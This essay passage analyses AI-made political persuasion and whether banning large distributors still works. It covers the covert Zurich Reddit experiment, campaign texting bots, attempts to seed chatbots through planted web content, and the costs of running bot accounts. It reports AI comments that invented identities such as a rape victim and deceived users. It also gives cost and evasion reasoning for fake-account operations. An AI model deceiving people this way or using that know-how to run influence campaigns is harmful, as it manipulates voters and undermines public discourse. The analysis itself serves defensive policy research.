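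From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary released without the researchers' names, describes three versions of the treatment. In the first, the AI models received only the post. In the second, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's posting history. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, a model chose the best, and a researcher checked it before it was posted.

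The AI comments earned deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time in the three versions, compared with 3% for human comments. The personal details made almost no difference, much as in the larger British experiments.

These rates cover 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. If the human figure includes comments on deleted posts, the comparison favours the AI. Counting every discarded post as a failure would lower the AI's average to about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder reported a separate tally of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. So the AI probably beat the average commenter, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

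Earning a delta is also a modest achievement, because the person who awards it had asked to hear the other side. The delta marks a public concession, and the researchers didn't ask later whether the new view had lasted.

Part of the success may have come from lying. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. In 43% the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or ethnicity, and in 65% it appealed to personal experience it couldn't have had. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't tell which version wrote each comment, so the released data can't show how much the invented identities helped.

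The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but argued that the subject's importance justified this and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether such a forum could still work once members suspected one another of being bots.

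The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. After Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish.

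The forum offered limited reach. The researchers commented on about nine posts a day and earned at most 137 deltas in four months, although other readers of each discussion also saw the comments. To reach more people, a campaign would have to join conversations whose participants had not asked for an argument, and its success rate would presumably fall.

The researchers reported that no user voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Both can be true, since Reddit can see account behavior that users can't. Still, the accounts evidently stayed active long enough for the experiment to finish.

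### Campaign texts and private messages

Political campaigns in the United States now openly use AI to converse with voters by text message. Convos, one company that sells this service, worked for ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number, according to NPR. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that by late October a growing number of campaigns were using chatbots to text voters before the midterm elections. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI".

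A person normally writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient replies. Marty Santalucia, of the texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. So between one in 200 and one in 50 of the people texted have a long conversation. This fits the firm's total of about one conversation per 100 texts, if short replies such as "stop" don't count as conversations.

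AI conversations still reach few people compared with a large channel. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court race, the campaign group that used Convos had about 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. If 2 to 5% of those people had changed their minds for good, about the rate survey experiments found, that would be 200 to 500 voters. The group's candidate won by a large margin, so these conversations are very unlikely to have decided the race.

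People's attention is the main limit on reaching them by text. One Ohio voter told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day, often without knowing who had sent them. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democratic campaigns with technology, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If AI leads more campaigns to send texts, the reply rate may fall for all of them.

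Companies and lawmakers also control access. Apple's iOS 26 changed how iPhones handle messages from unknown senders, according to *What's Actually Different About Texting in the 2026 Midterms*, a texting vendor's blog post. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in their first message that they are using a virtual assistant. These laws constrain campaigns that want to obey them, so they do little about a covert operation.

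WhatsApp's terms forbid bulk and automated messaging from ordinary accounts, which makes it harder to use for AI conversations, even though people in many countries use it all day. Businesses can pay for a service that automates messages to people who have agreed to receive them, and a broadcast list reaches only contacts who have saved the sender's number. WhatsApp can't read the messages, so it judges accounts by their behaviour, such as how many strangers they write to and how many recipients block or report them. That works better against an account that contacts thousands of people than against one that talks to a few dozen in groups it has joined. An operator who wanted to reach many people without being flagged would need many phone numbers, each with its own history.

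### General chatbots

More than a billion people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, far more than follow any Telegram channel. Users start these conversations themselves, so nobody has to pay to reach them or forward them anything. Outsiders might influence the answers by planting material on the web, and the companies that run the chatbots could change the answers directly.

Planted material can get into a chatbot's answer because a developer may include it in the text used to train the next model, or because the chatbot may find it while searching the web. The first route is slow, since nothing changes until the developer trains a new model. The second can work within hours of publication, but the page has to rank high in whatever search system the chatbot uses.

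Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so the operators are probably targeting the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. This is good evidence of the operators' intent, but it doesn't show that the method works, because developers filter and remove duplicates from their training text, and a chatbot that searches the web has millions of other pages to choose from. Planted articles probably have the best chance of influencing chatbots on obscure subjects, where few other pages exist.

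Ordinary publicity seems to influence chatbots' answers more reliably. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which researchers repeatedly asked chatbots about American politics. The chatbots cited mostly news coverage, though the most influential individual pages were explainers from news outlets and partisan sites. They also described the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one. The study's explanation is that models reproduce a message well when a party repeats it consistently in campaign material, official records and the news. A simpler explanation is that the Republican message was more coherent to begin with.

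If chatbots rely mostly on established outlets, persuasion through chatbots still depends on hubs, but those hubs are the outlets the chatbots draw on. A claim would have a good chance of reaching chatbot users if major news organisations repeated it, but a poor chance if it appeared only on unknown sites. Removing a Telegram superspreader would not change this.

The companies' own influence depends on how much a conversation shifts people's views when nobody designed it to persuade. Most experiments instead test chatbots that are told to persuade. In a study of more than 2,000 American adults, chatbots told to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved people a couple of points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale, according to Scientific American. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that outside such experiments it would be very hard to get people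 even to engage with these chatbots. That is a serious problem for a campaign with its own chatbot, but less of one for a company whose chatbot people already consult about other things.

Everyday political conversations with general chatbots can also shift views, according to research cited in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders. The eight-week experiment with a secretly biased chatbot suggests that the shifts would be small, about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, because the subject came up so rarely. Among 100 million users, that would still be a million people. But the secret bias also put users off, so any company that tried this would be taking a commercial risk.

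A chatbot can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, told the Deseret News, in the article KSL carried, that ChatGPT recommended a candidate to him in 2024 based on a Trump endorsement the candidate didn't have. An error like this can reach many people who ask the same question, each in a private conversation that fact-checkers don't see.

### Companies in place of superspreaders

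None of these routes needs a superspreader, but all of them depend on a fairly small number of companies. Meta runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google runs YouTube, a search engine, a large advertising system and Gemini. By this count, AI-made persuasion that avoids large channels depends on fewer decision-makers than forwarding on Telegram, where about 13,500 accounts did most of it.

Nobody is going to remove a company as they might a superspreader, so someone has to persuade or compel it to act, partly against its own interests. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures on which platforms' revenue depends, and that users often can't tell how many of the accounts around them are fake. They suggest that regulators use financial pressure to enforce the rules, for instance by excluding platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app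 stores. They also warn that governments could abuse such powers against platforms they dislike.

In the NATO centre's test, platforms had control over fake activity but made little use of it. No platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts that the researchers reported. TikTok, the only company that answered their questions, removed the bought engagement from the posts they had sent as examples but left it on their other posts.

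The suppliers of fake accounts are much less concentrated than the platforms. The researchers took phone-verification prices from an index of more than 500 sellers, so closing one would achieve little. Payments look like a better target. The researchers made ten payments in cryptocurrency, and all of them went to just three companies (Binance, Cryptomus and Heleket), which held or passed on the sellers' money. One seller's Binance account had received about $265,000 in 26 months. Ten payments are a tiny sample, and sellers could switch to other payment companies, but the market may be most concentrated at the firms that handle its money.

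Model providers have nearly complete control over their own chatbots' answers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to it, because suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. Providers have less control over what other people do with models. An operator can lie to a model about its purpose, as the Zurich researchers did, or run a downloadable model that no company can switch off.

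Large channels might also become more important again. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI-written posts flood the feeds, both users and ranking software may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame to choose posts. Small accounts, whether run by a person or a program, would then lose the reach that recommendation feeds gave them. Hackenburg and colleagues also think platforms are likely to demand more proof of identity as AI improves. That would make new accounts scarcer and established ones more valuable to anyone who could buy, hijack or borrow them.

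## Whether removing a few distributors works as well against AI-made content

An operator who loses a large channel can start more posts, open more accounts or hold more conversations, and AI makes some of these much cheaper than others. A short formula keeps the quantities apart:

**reach = S × a / (1 − R)**

Here *S* is the number of seeds, *a* is the number of people who see each post or forward, and *R* is the reproduction number, which depends heavily on the hubs in the network. If R is 0.8, one seed leads to 0.8 further shares on average, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The total, including the seed, is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 shares. The formula holds only when R is below 1, so that cascades die out. The formula counts exposures, which equal reach only if nobody sees the message twice.

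### The same removal for both kinds of content

Suppose a campaign posts 1,000 seeds, 100 people see each share, and R is 0.8. The campaign gets 500,000 exposures. If the platform removes the hubs and R falls to 0.4, it gets about 167,000. Whether a person or an AI model wrote the posts matters only when the operator tries to make up the loss.

| Campaign | Seeds | People who see each share | R | Exposures |
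|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written or AI-made, hubs in place | 1,000 | 100 | 0.8 | 500,000 |
| Human-written or AI-made, hubs removed | 1,000 | 100 | 0.4 | 167,000 |
| AI-made, three times as many seeds | 3,000 | 100 | 0.4 | 500,000 |
| AI-made, ten times as many seeds | 10,000 | 100 | 0.4 | 1,667,000 |
| AI-made, ten times as many seeds, few readers | 10,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 167,000 |

Tripling the number of seeds restores the original total, and an AI model can write the extra 2,000 posts for a few dollars. But the last row shows that ten times as many posts don't raise the total if a tenth as many people see each post.

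To restore its exposures, the campaign has to multiply its seeds by (1 − new R) / (1 − old R). If the removal cuts R from 0.95 to 0.4, the campaign needs 12 times as many seeds. If it cuts R from 0.2 to 0.1, the campaign needs only an eighth more. Removing hubs therefore causes the largest proportional loss of reach for the messages that spread best, whether people or AI wrote them.

Removing the hubs reduces a message's reach even more when R starts above 1. In the earlier worked example, it cut R from 3.4 to 0.1. If that network had a million accounts and kept its hubs, a message that took off would reach about 840,000 of them, and an operator posting from ordinary accounts would need about 14 attempts to get one. Without the hubs, each seed reaches about three people, so matching that audience would take at least 280,000 seeds, which would not be easy even with AI writing the text.

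### What simulated bans achieve

The fall from 0.8 to 0.4 assumes that the remaining users carry on as before. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, tested this kind of assumption on simulated networks of 50,000 accounts, tuned to match about 820,000 Italian tweets and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines. They banned five accounts partway through each run and compared the result with the usual shortcut, which is to run the simulation without a ban and subtract those accounts' activity afterwards.

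With the best method of choosing the five, the shortcut predicted that the share of low-quality content would fall by 7.5 percentage points, but it fell by only 5.9 under the live ban. About 21% of the expected benefit was lost because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts instead. With the next best method, the loss was 12%. If a fifth of the benefit were also lost in the example above, the campaign would keep about 237,000 exposures and would need only about twice as many seeds to recover.

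Choosing the right accounts mattered more than this reaction. Two other methods, including one that counted reposts, cut the low-quality share by less than one point. Lists also go out of date. In the real tweets, the five biggest spreaders accounted for about 65% of low-quality reshares a day after the researchers drew up the list, but about 40% after 120 days. The simulation includes no new accounts, so it can't show what happens when a banned operator returns with one.

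The simulated users in that study follow fixed rules, but other researchers have had AI models decide what each user does. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, reconstructed three hateful cascades from Bluesky and had a model estimate how likely each user was to reshare the post. Removing the 10% of users who had engaged most with toxic content shrank the cascades by 7.5% to 12.9% on dense networks, but the cascade grew on a sparse network.

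Removing a random tenth of the resharers would probably have made about as much difference. But Huang chose users by their past behaviour rather than by their number of connections, so this is a weak test of removing hubs. Removing resharers could also have done little to break up the real cascades, because 84% to 93% of the reposts came straight from the original post. Huang counted a repost as direct whenever the person followed nobody who had reposted earlier, so many of these people may have found the post in a feed. Removing the original account early would have stopped nearly all of the spread.

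*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) also covers bans on AI-simulated users. Most of the toxic content the bans prevented was what the banned users would have posted themselves, and the effect on other users was much smaller. The bans therefore mainly lowered S, the quantity that AI can raise most easily. A simulation described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives more support for removal, because blocking particular influencers was effective against misinformation, especially in heavy-tailed networks.

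AI models may be poor stand-ins for people in studies of this question. As its title indicates, *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) is about models that give too much weight to attitudes and too little to personal networks when they simulate who believes and shares misinformation. A simulation with that bias would probably understate the effect of removing a hub. In these studies, AI also simulates the audience, while the campaign's operator is an ordinary account. No published simulation seems to have tested the same removal against both a human-run and an AI-run campaign.

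### One channel or 10,000 accounts

One channel with a million readers produces a million exposures before any forwarding, and so do 10,000 accounts with 100 readers each. If readers in both cases are equally likely to forward what they see, and each exposure leads to 0.4 more on average (R = 0.4), the total is 1.67 million either way. Removing the channel would prevent all of these exposures until its owner rebuilt the audience, while removing ten of the 10,000 accounts would prevent only a thousandth of them.

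Some real networks already depend less on a few accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes 178 coordinated accounts that retweeted at least one of 12 misleading posts, 237 times in all. Of these accounts, 147 retweeted only one of the posts. Removing the other 31, or 17%, would have removed 38% of the retweets, while on Telegram the busiest 6% of forwarders did 90% of the forwarding. Part of the difference comes from the sample, since no account could stand out much with only 12 posts to retweet. Removing the accounts that promoted the wider cause most heavily would have worked less well, because they were often not among the 31. To find those 31, the platform would first have had to identify the misleading posts.

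Someone has to create the 10,000 accounts and supply their posts. Suppose a person paid $15 an hour takes two minutes to write a short post. Writing 10,000 different posts would then take 333 hours and cost $5,000. If an AI model wrote each post for a tenth of a cent, they would cost $10. A human operator could also avoid the $5,000 cost by posting the same text from every account, so AI lowers the cost of giving every account a different text.

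Platforms normally send a code to a phone number before opening an account, and sellers with large banks of SIM cards will receive that code for a fee. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, the fee averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp, 89 cents for Telegram, 10 cents for X and 8 cents for Meta. At those prices, 10,000 accounts would cost $10,200 on WhatsApp and $800 on Meta.

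How much that matters depends on how long each account lasts. The table assumes that a WhatsApp account joins one group where 100 people read its posts.

| Posts before the account is gone | Account cost per 1,000 exposures | Total with handwritten posts | Total with AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.20 | $15.20 | $10.21 |
| 10 | $1.02 | $6.02 | $1.03 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $5.10 | $0.11 |

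AI saves about a third of the cost if the platform catches each account after one post, and 98% if accounts survive for 100 posts. Almost all the cost of AI-written posts is the account. After four posts from one account, AI-written posts cost less than the lowest advertising price quoted earlier, $2.70 per thousand views. A platform that finds accounts quickly can therefore remove most of AI's cost advantage without judging any messages.

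The table assumes the operator gets 100 readers without having to attract them, which is realistic for public groups but not for networks built on followers. In August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which had posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Clemson University researcher checked the accounts X had blamed for the American backlash against data centres and found that most had no engagement. When *a* is close to zero, the number of posts hardly matters, whether people or AI wrote them.

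*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a platform with 10,000 users and 1,000 small AI-run accounts, and about half the users came into contact with at least one of those accounts. The users passed on little of the material, so R was presumably low and removing hubs would have changed little. But one AI-run account for every ten users is a very high ratio. At that ratio, a country with ten million users would need a million accounts, which would cost about $80,000 to verify on Meta's platforms and $890,000 on Telegram, not counting the cost of running them.

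### What the formula leaves out

Audiences overlap, so some people see the message more than once. If exposures fall at random on N people, the number who see it at least once is N × (1 − e^(−exposures/N)). In a city of 200,000 people, 500,000 exposures reach about 184,000. The 1,667,000 exposures from ten times as many seeds reach nearly everyone, but that adds only about 16,000 people. Overlap also weakens the effect of removing distributors. Cutting exposures from 500,000 to 167,000 reduces reach by 38%, compared with 67% in the formula that ignores overlap, and this applies equally to human-written posts.

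Because readers' attention is limited, the posts in a large enough campaign also start to displace one another. Repeating a theme has diminishing returns, even if the wording is new each time. Simulations can miss this. *IO Factory* reduces a post's weight only when the same user sees that same post again, so a reworded version of the argument presumably starts at full weight.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents ran simulated influence campaigns under different degrees of organisation. The more organised they were, the more alike their stories became and the more closely they timed their sharing, leaving traces of their coordination. Just telling the agents which others shared their goal produced almost as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote. The agents might support one another less if an operator told them to hide these patterns.

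All of these make AI's advantage smaller than the formula suggests, but other omissions make it larger. The formula treats every exposure as equal, but in the British experiments a conversation with an AI model moved opinion about one and a half times as much as a static message. An operator can also test many versions of a message on small audiences and post the best one everywhere, which Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to do at machine speed. If testing raised R from 0.4 to 0.6, exposures would rise by half with no extra seeds. Raising R from 0.7 to 0.9 would triple them. Testing therefore helps the operator most where the hubs are still in place, which is a reason to remove hubs even when the operator uses AI.

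The other omission is the replacement of removed accounts. The operators in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) were AI programs that each started with five active bots and 15 in reserve to activate after suspensions, so each could replace all five three times. Software can also keep hundreds of spare accounts posting about football or the weather until the operator needs them.

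### How other measures compare

Removing large accounts is one of several measures a platform or company can take. The table shows which quantity each measure lowers, where "effect" means the effect per exposure.

| Measure | What it lowers | Whether cheap generation weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing large accounts | *a*, for what the removed accounts post, and *R* | Little if the operator depends on those accounts. Otherwise more seeds can make up for the lower *R* |
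| Forwarding limits | *R* | Partly, because a newly written post is not a forward |
| Matching copies of checked claims | *S* and *R* | Yes, heavily, because every version can be different |
| Limits on new accounts and bulk messages | *S* | Hardly, because the limits ignore the text |
| Advertiser checks | *S*, for paid posts | Hardly, though AI may make false documents cheaper |
| Bans by model providers | *S* and effect | Yes, if another provider or a downloadable model can do the work |

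To find copies of a post that fact-checkers have reviewed, a platform stores a numerical fingerprint of the post and compares new posts with it. A picture's fingerprint can still match after cropping or compression, and software can compare the meaning of two texts. A looser comparison catches more rewordings but also more innocent posts, including ones that report or rebut the claim.

Suppose the software catches 95% of exact copies and 40% of rewordings. If an operator posts one text 10,000 times, 500 posts get through, compared with 6,000 if AI writes 10,000 versions of it. The operator can also change the argument. Fact-checkers then have to start again, and their time is limited, while the operator can easily produce more text. WhatsApp can't compare messages this way on its servers because they are encrypted.

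A rule that lets a new account message only five strangers a day works the same way however often the message is reworded. Messaging 10,000 strangers in one day would take 2,000 new accounts. This kind of rule most restricts the operator's scarce resource, accounts that people will let into their chats. It also inconveniences genuine newcomers, and it doesn't restrict old accounts that an operator has bought or hijacked.

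Forwarding limits also apply whatever a message says, but an operator with 3,000 accounts in 3,000 groups can post to each group directly. The limits would still slow readers who wanted to pass the posts on.

Verifying fake accounts could be made more expensive. Across platforms, verification cost an average of 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*, reports these prices and also shows that fake accounts become more expensive before national elections, by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but not on platforms such as Facebook. The researchers' explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs local ones. Limits on new accounts are therefore more promising on the messaging apps than elsewhere.

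Prices can mislead because cheap verifications often fail. The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify fake American accounts on Facebook worked 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to block. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the index should eventually show whether it raised prices.

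Delaying posts also limits their spread without anyone having to check their content, but the delay must be long. In Huang's simulations, holding a post for up to half an hour prevented less than 1.5% of the cascade. Holding it for six hours prevented 42% of the hateful spread on average and 13% of the spread of a harmless post.

Bans by model providers matter most for conversation, where model quality affects persuasiveness, and less for short posts, which a small downloadable model can write well enough. Even in conversation, bans would not stop someone from using the model described earlier that runs on a laptop.

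### Where the audience comes from

Removing a few distributors should work about as well against AI-made content as against human-written content when both depend on the same existing hubs, because both would lose the same readers. In the Telegram network that Shah and colleagues mapped, false stories that crossed from one community of channels to another got 3.1 times as many views as those that stayed in one. An AI-written story would need the same crossings. Removing the channels that link communities would leave the original sources in place, as it does for human-written stories.

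Removing a few distributors works less well when AI-made content starts from many small accounts with their own readers. It still lowers R, but the operator can compensate with more seeds if accounts are cheap and last for more than a few posts. Public groups on messaging apps seem most vulnerable to this seeding because a new member gets an audience immediately. Removing the largest accounts would also achieve little in feeds that recommend posts from strangers, where *a* depends mainly on the company's ranking.

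Removing a few distributors does almost nothing to limit one-to-one AI conversations. Each conversation has one reader and causes no forwards, so *a* is 1, R is 0 and reach equals S. The number of people who will answer limits reach, and distributors don't affect that number unless the operator uses them to find people.

Current evidence mostly suggests that AI-made content reaches large audiences through existing hubs and recommendation feeds. The small accounts that X exposed had almost no engagement, AI conversations with voters number only in the tens of thousands, and the most-watched AI-made videos reached their viewers through TikTok's feed. The evidence for Telegram and WhatsApp is thinner and older, but it suggests that established networks distribute most AI-made material there, so removing large distributors should still work about as well as before AI.

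That judgement could quickly become outdated for public groups. A WhatsApp account costs about a dollar, joining a group is free, and AI can already write the posts. But nobody has yet demonstrated software that keeps thousands of such accounts welcome in their groups for months.
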